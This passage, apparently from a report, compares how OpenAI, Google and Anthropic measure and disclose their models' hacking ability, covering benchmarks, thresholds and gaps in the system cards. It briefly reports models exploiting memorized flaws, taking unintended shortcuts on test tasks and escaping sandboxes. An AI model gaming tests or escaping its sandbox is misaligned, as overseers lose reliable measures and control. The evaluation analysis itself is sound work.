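Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's other internal test, has 22 targets modeled on software the company uses. The model receives the source code and must find a way to read a protected flag. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown, so Astra can't have remembered those from published reports. This makes the test one of the cleaner comparisons in the card, although 22 targets is a small sample.

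The table also includes GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model that OpenAI added to the card in an appendix on September 22. Astra's ExploitGym score comes from OpenAI's launch figures, as reported in Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Where the card gives Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Chart only | 81.7% | 100% | Text |
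| ExploitBench, Internal Port | Chart only | 5.5% | 31.5% | Chart, then text from September 22 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 22.1% | 42.4% | Chart only |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 66.3% | 85.4% | Chart, then text from September 22 |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | 68.7% | – | 99.2% | Text |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | Text |
| Cyber verdict | High | High | Critical | Text |

When the card first came out, its text gave no figures for three of the six tests, so readers had to estimate them from charts. The September appendix is about two smaller models, but it supplies most of the missing figures because OpenAI compares those models with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. As with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the best source of exact figures on the flagship was an appendix about a lesser model.

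Astra's lead is about six percentage points on SEC-Bench Pro but ten targets to one on Sandbox Bench. The tests measure different skills, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at finding flaws in JavaScript engines. Astra improved more at turning flaws into working attacks, which fits OpenAI's earlier statement that GPT-5.6 could build only pieces of an exploit.

### Three obstacles to comparison

OpenAI names three problems that affect comparisons between these scores and others. After the GPT-5.6 card, it changed ExploitBench's scoring formula to match the public leaderboard more closely and updated the systems that run the test, which together raised scores slightly. Subtracting the score in the GPT-5.6 card from Astra's 100% therefore overstates the improvement. The chart in the Astra card is a better basis for comparison because it shows both models together.

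OpenAI replaced SEC-Bench Pro's public grader, which couldn't always trace a problem to the right part of the code. OpenAI believes this capped the scores. A second AI agent now reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant code makes the submitted input harmless. This is probably more accurate, but outside groups that use the original grader may get lower scores for the same model. OpenAI reported the improvement to the test's maintainer, so the two methods may converge.

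The third problem is contamination, which OpenAI suspects inflated Astra's perfect ExploitBench score. When Astra switched to a flaw it had memorized, the attack could earn full credit, because ExploitBench accepts any attack that ends with the model running its own commands. ExploitGym's judge would have rejected it for not using the intended flaw.

The gap between Astra's 100% on ExploitBench and its 31.5% on the Internal Port doesn't measure the effect of memory alone, because the two scores count attempts differently. On the Internal Port, 31.5% of 20 flaws would be 6.3 flaws, so the figure must be an average over repeated attempts. ExploitBench pools five attempts. If Astra had a 31.5% chance of exploiting each new flaw on any one attempt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 85% of them. Some flaws are surely harder than others, which would lower the pooled figure.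 Pooled scoring could therefore explain much of the gap but not all of it. Memory may explain the rest, or the new flaws may be harder to exploit.

### Irregular's results

OpenAI also published results from Irregular, which ran three of its own test suites on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without access to the public internet.

The largest suite, FrontierCyber, tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let a person without an account read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

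Astra's average success rate was 59% on CyScenarioBench, a suite of ten long attack scenarios, and it solved nine of them at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and solved six at least once. GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11% in March on what appears to be the same suite, which then had 11 scenarios. If it is the same suite, Irregular's results can be compared from before to after OpenAI changed its own tests, although the comparison with March is inexact because the suite now has one fewer scenario.

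Irregular's third suite has 22 short challenges, of which Astra solved 20. Astra succeeded every time in vulnerability research and simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time in evading detection. This weakness is important for predicting real attacks, since most of the other tests have no defenders to avoid. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. Success rates alone don't show this saving, which matters to an attacker with a limited budget.

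### How the verdict follows from the evidence

In the biology section of the card, OpenAI gives an indicative threshold for each test it still uses. It based some of these thresholds on experts' scores and others on surveys of outside specialists. The text of the cyber section gives no thresholds, so readers can't check whether Astra passed a mark that OpenAI had set in advance.

The scores show roughly where the models on each side of the Critical line ended up. GPT-5.6-Cyber, rated High, solved 32.1% of the ExploitGym challenges, while Astra, rated Critical, solved 42.4%. On Sandbox Bench, the models rated High all solved one target and Astra solved ten. If OpenAI used fixed cutoffs on these tests, they would lie in those gaps. But the scores more likely served as general support, because none of the six tests matches the definition of Critical. ExploitBench and ExploitGym start with known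 flaws, and SRE-Bench involves no attack. Sandbox Bench uses unknown flaws, but in software that OpenAI doesn't rely on as its main protection.

The two expert-led trials come much closer. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code of a hardened target and common research tools. They were not allowed to offer it any ideas, which is stricter than normal practice, where a researcher points the model to a promising part of the program and stops it from wasting time. Astra built a working browser attack that escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. It also attacked the core of an operating system and, within 12 hours, found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the machine.

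OpenAI doesn't state which of the two conditions Astra met. Its summary says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step, which is close to the wording of the first condition. The word "many" is harder to support, because the card describes two successful attacks on hardened systems, both from OpenAI's own trials. The attack on the operating system works only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. The unknown flaws that Astra found in Irregular's tests and in V8 make it more plausible that the model could repeat these successes on other systems, but Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets is evidence against it.

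The two sets of findings may be less contradictory than they look. OpenAI gave Astra web access, dozens of helper agents and more than a day to attack the browser. Irregular tested offline and may mean something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI does by "hardened". The Critical verdict is an extrapolation from a few cases, but a reasonable one, especially since a model that breaks into one major browser and one operating system can probably break into others.

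OpenAI assessed the smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, using only the automated tests. GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Luna did worse, so the Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating below Critical. A reader can largely retrace that decision from the published scores.

### What OpenAI withholds

OpenAI doesn't name the browser, the operating system or the programs in Sandbox Bench. It also leaves out the exact configurations of the browser and operating system and how the attacks worked. It withholds these details because the flaws may still be unpatched. Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and wait for a fix before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Details of a working attack on a popular browser could put a very large number of people at risk, and even the target's name would tell attackers where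 to look.

The practice makes outside checking harder, because much of the verdict depends on how well protected the targets were. Even OpenAI's experts noticed the missing protections in the browser trial only after Astra had succeeded. Outsiders couldn't have caught this mistake, and the September 1 post leaves it out, describing only the successful attack.

The published accounts of the operating-system trial don't quite match either. In its September 1 post, OpenAI wrote that Astra combined several flaws into one attack. In the card, it wrote that Astra found several flaws and used one for the attack. Perhaps Astra did both in separate runs. Combining flaws usually takes more skill, so the difference affects how hard the task was. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners can resolve the discrepancy without the technical details.

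The security reason weakens once the maintainers have released a fix and users have installed it. OpenAI could then name the targets and describe the protections they had. It has done something similar with other models. Help Net Security reported in its article on GPT-5.6-Cyber that Google had fixed one flaw OpenAI found and had given it a public identifier. OpenAI kept the names of several other affected products private.

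### After Astra

OpenAI gave more specific examples for GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of Astra that it released to a small group of approved customers in November. The launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and developed working exploits for 948 of them. With the same research software, GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarizes the announcement's figures. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, and outsiders can check this result because Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated the flaws as high severity and released fixes.

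GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, about six points higher than Astra, and OpenAI rated both models Critical. Critical is the highest level in the framework, so the verdict can't reflect any further progress. The earlier "not High" ratings similarly didn't distinguish between weaker models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reports that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol met the Critical threshold, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra's rating stayed the same, but Sol's rose from High, the rating OpenAI had given GPT-6 Sol only eight weeks earlier, when it solved 5.5% of the Internal Port. The cyber section now separates the tests that inform the Critical assessment from "additional informational assessments", which makes it easier to see which results bear on the verdict.

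Two weeks later, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided evidence from outside OpenAI, with results from the hardest simulated company network AISI has built. According to the full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experts had reviewed the network's security design, and AISI had deliberately left no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

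This result bears on the second condition for Critical, a complete attack from a broad goal, for which OpenAI's own card has less evidence. It supports both the verdict on Astra and the earlier decision to keep GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, so the success rate separates them from GPT-5.6 Sol but can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better at hacking than the other Astra model.

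## Google: score tables, short verdicts and a long report

The detail in Google's reporting on its models' hacking ability has fallen and then risen again. In mid-2025 the company published the number of tasks its leading models solved at each difficulty level. For its February 2026 flagship, it gave a verdict and no cyber score. In October 2026 it published a safety report of more than 90 pages on Gemini 4 Argon, including seven pages on cybersecurity. Google also replaced its tests and rewrote its cyber threshold during this period, so neither the scores nor the verdicts form a continuous series.

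### The first tests

When Google introduced Gemini in December 2023, it described its hacking test results in words. According to the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), the larger models with access to a command line could solve "various entry-level, tactical challenges", but every model struggled with tasks requiring long exploration and planning. The models were also bad at recognizing security flaws in source code.

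Researchers at Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, published the test suite in a 2024 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The suite had three sets of capture-the-flag tasks, which Google used until late 2025. The easy set was InterCode-CTF, a public collection from which Google at first used 81 tasks. Google wrote the 13 medium tasks itself and took 13 hard ones from Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also lists three tests of whether a model can detect vulnerabilities.

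Google later released its 13 in-house tasks as open-source code that runs on Inspect, AISI's testing software. Anyone can therefore run the same tasks on another developer's model, which isn't possible with OpenAI's internal CTF set. However, the published tasks may end up in future models' training data.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives before its card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the model still had no card on April 9. Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish a report with every major model release, including the results of dangerous-capability tests where it could responsibly disclose them. It had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at a summit in Seoul. A spokesperson told the reporters that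 Google had tested the model before launch and that the documents were "forthcoming". The company didn't answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

The card came out within the following month. The May 9 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) updates an earlier one. In it, Google labels the March release "Experimental" and explains that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models become generally available. The public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this schedule is harder to justify than it would be for a prototype with a few testers.

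The delay mattered particularly for cybersecurity because the March version was the first Gemini model to reach Google's alert threshold for hacking. People had been using it for at least two weeks before Google disclosed this.

### The Gemini 2.5 scores

Google tested the Gemini 2.5 models on its three older CTF sets and on a new one, the key skills benchmark. To build the new set, it studied real attacks and identified four skills that attackers need: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and staying hidden. An outside company supplied the tasks. Google rates the easy ones as suitable for a college student, the medium ones for a graduate student and the hard ones for an experienced security professional.

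The table combines results from the May card, the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think is a version of Gemini that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (easy) | In-house set (medium) | Hack The Box (hard) | Key skills (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, March version | 75 of 76 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 6 of 8 / 11 of 28 / 4 of 12 |
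| 2.5 Pro, May version | – | – | – | 5 of 8 / 13 of 28 / 4 of 12 |
| 2.5 Pro, June version | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 7 of 8 / 14 of 28 / 6 of 12 |
| 2.5 Deep Think, August | 73 of 76 | 13 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 6 of 8 / 17 of 28 / 4 of 12 |

By the middle of 2025, the models solved nearly all the InterCode tasks and almost none of the Hack The Box tasks. The InterCode score fell slightly from version to version, which is probably noise near the maximum. Google acknowledged in the technical report that these older sets gave "little signal" about how the new models compared with earlier ones.

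The key skills results are more informative, but the scores in the two summary tables are not directly comparable. Deep Think solved four hard tasks and the June version of 2.5 Pro solved six. In a note under a chart in the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind explains that it had made a few tasks more realistic, and therefore harder, since the technical report. On the revised tasks, Deep Think did better overall than 2.5 Pro.

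Google's scoring rule is also generous, because it counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Google gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each key skills task, while OpenAI allows 12 for its CTF scores. The older Gemini models in Google's chart got only 10 to 30 attempts, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. A model with a 3% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 26% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 78% chance in 50. Google also left out five tasks for Gemini 2.0 Pro and warned that this model's results weren't directly comparable.

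Google did handle one comparison well. It re-ran Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, and plotted the new score beside the one it had originally published. The new score was much higher, which Google DeepMind attributed to further training of the model and better scaffolding. Without the new score, readers would have credited the newer models with gains that came partly from better testing. Google also explained that it had cut the number of InterCode tasks from 81 to 76 because five needed internet access, which it doesn't allow in these tests for security reasons.

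Outside groups tested the May version of 2.5 Pro in simulated company networks, some with active defenses. They could turn off the safety filters, as could any developer using Google's AI Studio. *Gemini 2.5* summarizes the results in one sentence, describing 2.5 Pro as capable at cybersecurity tasks, and markedly more so than 1.5 Pro. Google did not name the groups or publish their scores. OpenAI has been more open, since its cards name Irregular and give its success rates.

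### How alert thresholds work

Google had two critical capability levels for cybersecurity in 2025. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organizations. It would reach the uplift level if it helped people carry out high-impact attacks at a tenth of the usual cost or less. Google judged that none of the Gemini 2.5 models had reached either level, but that all were above the alert threshold for uplift.

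Google tests its models at regular intervals and after unusually large jumps in ability, so a model could reach a critical level between two rounds of tests. To guard against this, Google sets an alert threshold low enough that, if today's model is below it, models developed before the next round are unlikely to reach the critical level.

Suppose a critical level lies at 80 points and models gain at most 20 points between rounds of testing (both numbers are invented). The alert threshold should then be at 60. If a model scores 55, its successors can reach at most 75 before Google tests again. If it scores 65, it is still below the critical level, but the next version could score 85.

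Readers learn more from an alert than from a yes-or-no verdict. In 2025 a plain "not reached" would have put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same category as Gemini 1.5 Pro. From the alert, they learned that Google thought a revision "in the next few months" could reach the critical level. The alert also led Google to test cyber ability more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Google still judged its flagship to be below the critical level in February 2026, but this doesn't discredit the alert, which is supposed to come early.

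Once models have crossed the alert threshold, the alert, like a verdict, doesn't distinguish between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are all listed as above the alert threshold and below the critical level, although their abilities differ greatly. Google also hasn't published the value of the cyber threshold, so readers can infer only that the March 2025 scores were high enough.

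Google sets these thresholds by judgment and can move them. For its tests of AI research ability, it put the alert threshold above the level of human experts because the tasks are short and self-contained, which makes them relatively easy for AI. Under its April 2026 framework, Google may change an alert threshold after a model crosses it, if the model is still far from the critical level. Google had already done something similar in biology. Deep Think reached the alert threshold in August 2025, Google revised its framework in September, and in November the newer Gemini 3 Pro was below the recalibrated threshold.

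The safety margin may also have shrunk. Google described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels in 2025, but as "marginally earlier" in its April 2026 framework. If the new wording reflects a real change, an alert in 2026 is a more serious warning than one in 2025.

### Gemini 3 Pro: 11 of 12, and 0 of 13

In November 2025 Google published a separate safety report for its next flagship model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has two main cyber results: Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key skills tasks, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and none of 13 new tasks that simulate complete attacks.

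Gemini 3 Pro was very likely a much better hacker than 2.5 Pro, but the rise from six to 11 is not a precise measure of the gain. This time, Google allowed up to 200 attempts per task, depending on the model and the difficulty, and let the model search the web. Both changes make success more likely. In two of the 11 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the records and counted both tasks because they concluded that the model could probably have solved them properly. A stricter count would give nine. But the six may come from the technical report, before Google made some of the tasks harder, in which case the comparison understates the progress.

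The 13 new tasks, which Google calls v2, each involve several steps, while an older task covers one difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. In a v2 task, the model might have to explore a network, break into one machine, map what it can reach from there and break into another. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of four steps would finish all four only 41% of the time. But Google gives a model at least ten attempts and counts a task as solved if one succeeds, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero suggests that most v2 tasks contained a step it could hardly ever complete. Google published no partial results, so readers can't tell whether the model usually failed at the first step or the last.

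The verdict depended heavily on v2. In the spring, Google had argued that 2.5 Pro was below the critical level because it struggled with hard tasks, which were "representative of real-world scenarios". Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of those tasks, so Google could no longer use that argument. Although a developer can always write a harder test once a model passes the old one, this harder test is easy to defend, because a high-impact attack requires many steps in a row and Google had begun developing v2 because it expected the old tasks to become too easy. Google's case is weaker in that it described the v2 results as preliminary and gave almost no details about the tasks.

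Google's method for estimating danger also makes it plausible that a model could solve 11 of 12 hard tasks and still fall short of the threshold. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases. Experts then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. If a model could do all the work in phases that make up 80% of an attack's cost, the attack would still cost a fifth as much as before, while the original uplift threshold required a tenfold reduction.

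By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, however, Google had replaced the cost-reduction criterion with the current one, added harm at severe scale. The new criterion is closer to what people worry about, but outsiders will find it harder to check, because Google would have to estimate how many attacks would happen and how much damage they would do. Google also changed the baseline, from the AI tools of 2024 in the May 2025 card to a world without generative AI in the current framework. The new baseline makes any model's contribution look larger, while the requirement of severe harm may make the threshold harder to reach. The "not reached" verdicts of August 2025 and November 2025 are therefore based on different criteria.

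Google also stopped assessing the autonomy level and retired the three older CTF sets that had provided the evidence for it. According to Google DeepMind, these sets added little to the key skills results. This was true of InterCode and the in-house set, which the models had nearly or completely solved. It is less clear for Hack The Box, where the best Gemini model had solved only three of 13 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's score on that set would have helped readers compare it with the earlier models.

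Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but had trouble with hard ones. They tested an earlier version that Google considered similar to the final one. As with 2.5 Pro, Google didn't name the testers or give their scores.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro: an increase without a number

Three months later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's nine-page *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives no cyber score. Google ran extra cyber tests because Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold. It found that the new model had greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and was still above the alert threshold, but didn't help attackers enough to reach the critical level.

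This is slightly more than a bare verdict because it gives the direction of change, but the increase could be small or large. On the 12 hard key skills tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro could have beaten its predecessor by at most one task. If the increase was larger than that, Google must have seen it elsewhere, most likely on v2, where Gemini 3 Pro scored zero. In November Google wrote that it hoped to report more about v2. A v2 score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even one or two tasks out of 13, would have been the most useful cyber figure in the card.

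The same table in the card gives many numbers for other risks. On a set of AI research tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 times the score of a human reference solution, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google gives no reason for leaving out the cyber score, and lack of space can't explain it. Security is a possible but weak reason for withholding a simple count of solved tasks, since Google had published such a count three months earlier.

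The card includes one cyber finding that a score alone wouldn't have provided. Google tested the model with and without Deep Think mode, which uses much more computing. Deep Think didn't improve the model's hacking, and the model did considerably worse with it once Google accounted for cost. One plausible explanation is that an attacker gains more from many cheap attempts than from a few expensive ones.

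For more details, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report. This report explains the tests, but it came out before Gemini 3.1 Pro and has only the older model's scores. Those scores, 11 of 12 and 0 of 13, are no longer current, according to Google.

Google's framework makes such trails likely. The company fully reassesses a later version only if it finds that the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier safety judgment. For models behind the frontier, it may do only the initial check for such an improvement. The verdict on a cheaper model, such as one in Google's Flash line, could therefore depend mainly on tests of a different model. This is a sensible way to save effort when the cheaper model is clearly weaker, but it leaves no record of how quickly the cheap models are catching up.

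### Tracked levels and the promise to disclose

In April 2026 Google added a second kind of threshold to its framework, the tracked capability level. It covers harm that is significant but not severe, and is lower than a critical level, which marks the point where a model could contribute to severe harm. An alert threshold only indicates that a critical level may be near. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google has to assess the remaining risk and decide whether its safeguards are adequate. At a critical level, it also has to write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

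Google introduced one tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that could evade human oversight. It set none for cybersecurity but left open the possibility of adding more. In mid-2025 Google had two critical levels for cybersecurity and one for weapons of mass destruction, but since April 2026 it has had one threshold for cybersecurity and two for these weapons. A lower cybersecurity level might have helped readers distinguish between some of the models that all had the status "above alert, below critical".

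The framework commits Google to little disclosure. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate governments, which may include test results and plans for safeguards. A model above the critical level doesn't meet this condition if Google believes that its safeguards are working. Google may also consider informing other organizations. The framework contains no commitment to publish scores, whereas OpenAI's framework commits it to publishing capability results for major releases, with room for redactions. Apart from any legal duties, Google was therefore free to publish tables, as it did in 2025, or a single paragraph, as it did in February 2026.

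### Gemini 4 Argon

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on October 1 that Google had released the model first to a selected group of security defenders. Google announced that the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. The company's introduction to its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on October 13. This gap is less troubling than the one in 2025, because only vetted users had access at first. Google's framework allows it to skip the full capability assessment for a small, low-risk release to trusted testers.

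Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is about ten times as long as the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. The cyber chapter covers threat models, the assessment against the critical level, the methods Google used to draw out the model's full ability, and independent testing. Other parts of the report discuss how well Google's safeguards cover cyber misuse and resist attempts to get around them. The assessment against the critical level is about two pages long for cybersecurity and 11 for harmful manipulation. Unlike the weapons chapter, the cyber chapter has no assessment against a tracked level, because there is no tracked level for cyber.

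Google reportedly could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Google defined this verdict in the Gemini 3 Pro report for cases where the evidence doesn't settle the question, and it takes precautions in those cases. The verdict resembles OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and further study can change it in either direction. OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and confirmed it in September. Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level in biology, but later concluded that it had not.

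Argon also reportedly completed all 12 of the simulated attacks in Google's tests. If these come from the v2 set, Google's models went from zero to a perfect score in 11 months, and the missing result for Gemini 3.1 Pro would have shown whether the rise was gradual or sudden. If Google followed its usual rule, a task counted as solved when the model succeeded in any of its attempts, so 12 of 12 could describe a model that nearly always succeeds or one that usually fails. Either way, the test can't measure an improvement in the next model.

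## Anthropic: many cyber scores without a formal cyber threshold

Throughout 2025 Anthropic tested how well its Claude models could hack, but it had no formal threshold, so it couldn't publish a threshold verdict in place of its scores. By June 2026 the company had two tiers of cyber risk, and its cards included verdicts. The June card gives both a verdict and exact results on four tests, which is evidence against the idea that verdicts displace numbers. Anthropic did end two series of scores in 2026, but it gave saturation as the reason both times.

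### Two tiers from a compliance document

In 2025 Anthropic tracked hacking ability under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and later versions of the policy still seem to lack a formal cyber threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, published in June, refers to version 3.3 of the policy. The card's chapter on the policy covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misaligned models. Hacking has a separate chapter, with tiers from another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in which Anthropic explains how it meets legal requirements such as California's AI transparency law.

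- In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful technical help with cyber operations that use known techniques, but large operations still need human input.
- In Tier 2, a model conducts whole operations on its own, develops "novel" offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its foothold.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, the lower tier. The verdict had little influence on the company's decisions, because Anthropic still added safeguards that it thought the test results justified. It had similarly limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, after a jump in the model's ability to find and exploit flaws without help.

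In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 again gave a verdict of Tier 1 but added that the model was "getting closer to Tier 2". The model was completing more tasks on its own, but Anthropic had not yet seen novel offensive capability. The verdict therefore depends heavily on what "novel" means. Finding an unknown flaw is evidently not enough, since Mythos Preview could already do that. Anthropic probably means new methods of attack, because it defines Tier 1 by the use of known ones.

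None of the four scored tests in the September card measures this. Three start from known flaws, and the fourth grades how much control the model gains over a program, whatever method it uses. A reader can't name a score that would move a model into Tier 2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that scores on Anthropic's biology tests rise with each model and nobody outside the company knows which score would trigger the next threshold.

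OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on the day the Mythos 5.1 card came out. The two verdicts don't show that Astra was better at hacking, because a model can reach OpenAI's Critical rating with familiar methods, while Anthropic's Tier 2 requires novelty.

### The scores in each card

Anthropic's 2025 cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 already covered hacking, although the company had no formal cyber threshold. It tested Claude 4 on 58 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks in five categories, three simulated networks and 39 tasks from Cybench, a public CTF set. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), however, is a single paragraph with no scores. It reports that the larger model, Opus 4, had become better at changing its approach when something failed but still lost track of long plans after unexpected obstacles. It refers readers to a report by Anthropic's testing partner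 Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, for the results.

Anthropic (2026) published the Mythos Preview card on April 7. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, also gives scores for several older models, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The table combines the summary's scores with those in the text of the June and September cards. A dash means none of the three sources gives a score in its text.

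| Model | Cybench | CyberGym | Firefox 147, full exploits | OSS-Fuzz, targets with top score | ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 89% | 51% | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% | At most 15.2% | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100% | 83.1% | 72.4%, later 70.8% | 12 | 9.90 |
| Opus 4.8 | Retired | 78.1% | 8.8% | 0 | 5.56 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Retired | 83.8% | 88.4% | 13 | 10.75 |
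| Opus 5 | – | – | 52.4% | 4 | – |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Retired | Retired | 98.0% | 17 | 12.61 |

Anthropic usually tests a new model alongside one or two older ones, so readers can follow at least one test from each release to the next. With Astra, OpenAI broke this kind of continuity between its own releases.

Anthropic also reports some results that don't fit its main claim. In the June card, it wrote that Mythos 5 met or exceeded Mythos Preview across its internal tests. In the same card, it quotes AISI's finding that early versions of Mythos 5 never completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system. Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten attempts.

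Two later releases continue the upward trend. Anthropic's September 22 *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model equaled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. If Anthropic kept the Firefox test, Opus 5.5 produced at least 245 full exploits in 250 attempts. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic had found further improvement in discovering vulnerabilities.

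### How Cybench ran out

Cybench has 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 39 of them for Claude 4 but only 35 for Mythos Preview, because of constraints in its testing systems. Omitting even a few tasks can matter when scores are near the maximum, since a model that solves all 35 is guaranteed only 87.5% on the full 40.

Opus 4.5 scored 89%, which is equivalent to about 31 of 35 tasks, so later models could gain at most four. Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, reached 96%. Opus 4.6 then scored 100% on a single attempt per task, and so did Mythos Preview. (Mythos Preview is often remembered as the model that saturated Cybench, but Opus 4.6 has the same score in the same chart.)

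Cybench showed no difference between those two models, but Mythos Preview scored far higher on the harder tests. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description, the score rose from 67% to 83%. In the Firefox test, the share of attempts with at least partial success rose from 15.2% to 84.0%.

Saturation also affected comparisons between companies. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, while newer ones such as ExploitBench showed a large gap. In Anthropic's own runs of ExploitBench, Mythos Preview captured 69% of the available steps and GPT-5.5 captured 34%.

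Anthropic had stopped running Cybench by the time of Opus 4.8. Readers lost very little, since another score of 100% would have added no information. Anthropic had also retired CyberGym because of saturation by September, but that is harder to justify because Mythos 5 had failed to reproduce the right flaw in about 240 of the test's 1,507 tasks.

A test can saturate below 100% if the remaining tasks are faulty or too vague to identify one particular flaw. There is some evidence that this happened with CyberGym. Mythos 5 made the program crash in 99.4% of the tasks, so it nearly always found a flaw, though not always the intended one. It also scored less than one percentage point above Mythos Preview. But the two models were close on OSS-Fuzz too, so the CyberGym scores may have leveled off because Mythos 5 wasn't much better at finding flaws. A final CyberGym score for Mythos 5.1 would have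 helped readers decide between these explanations.

### The replacement tests

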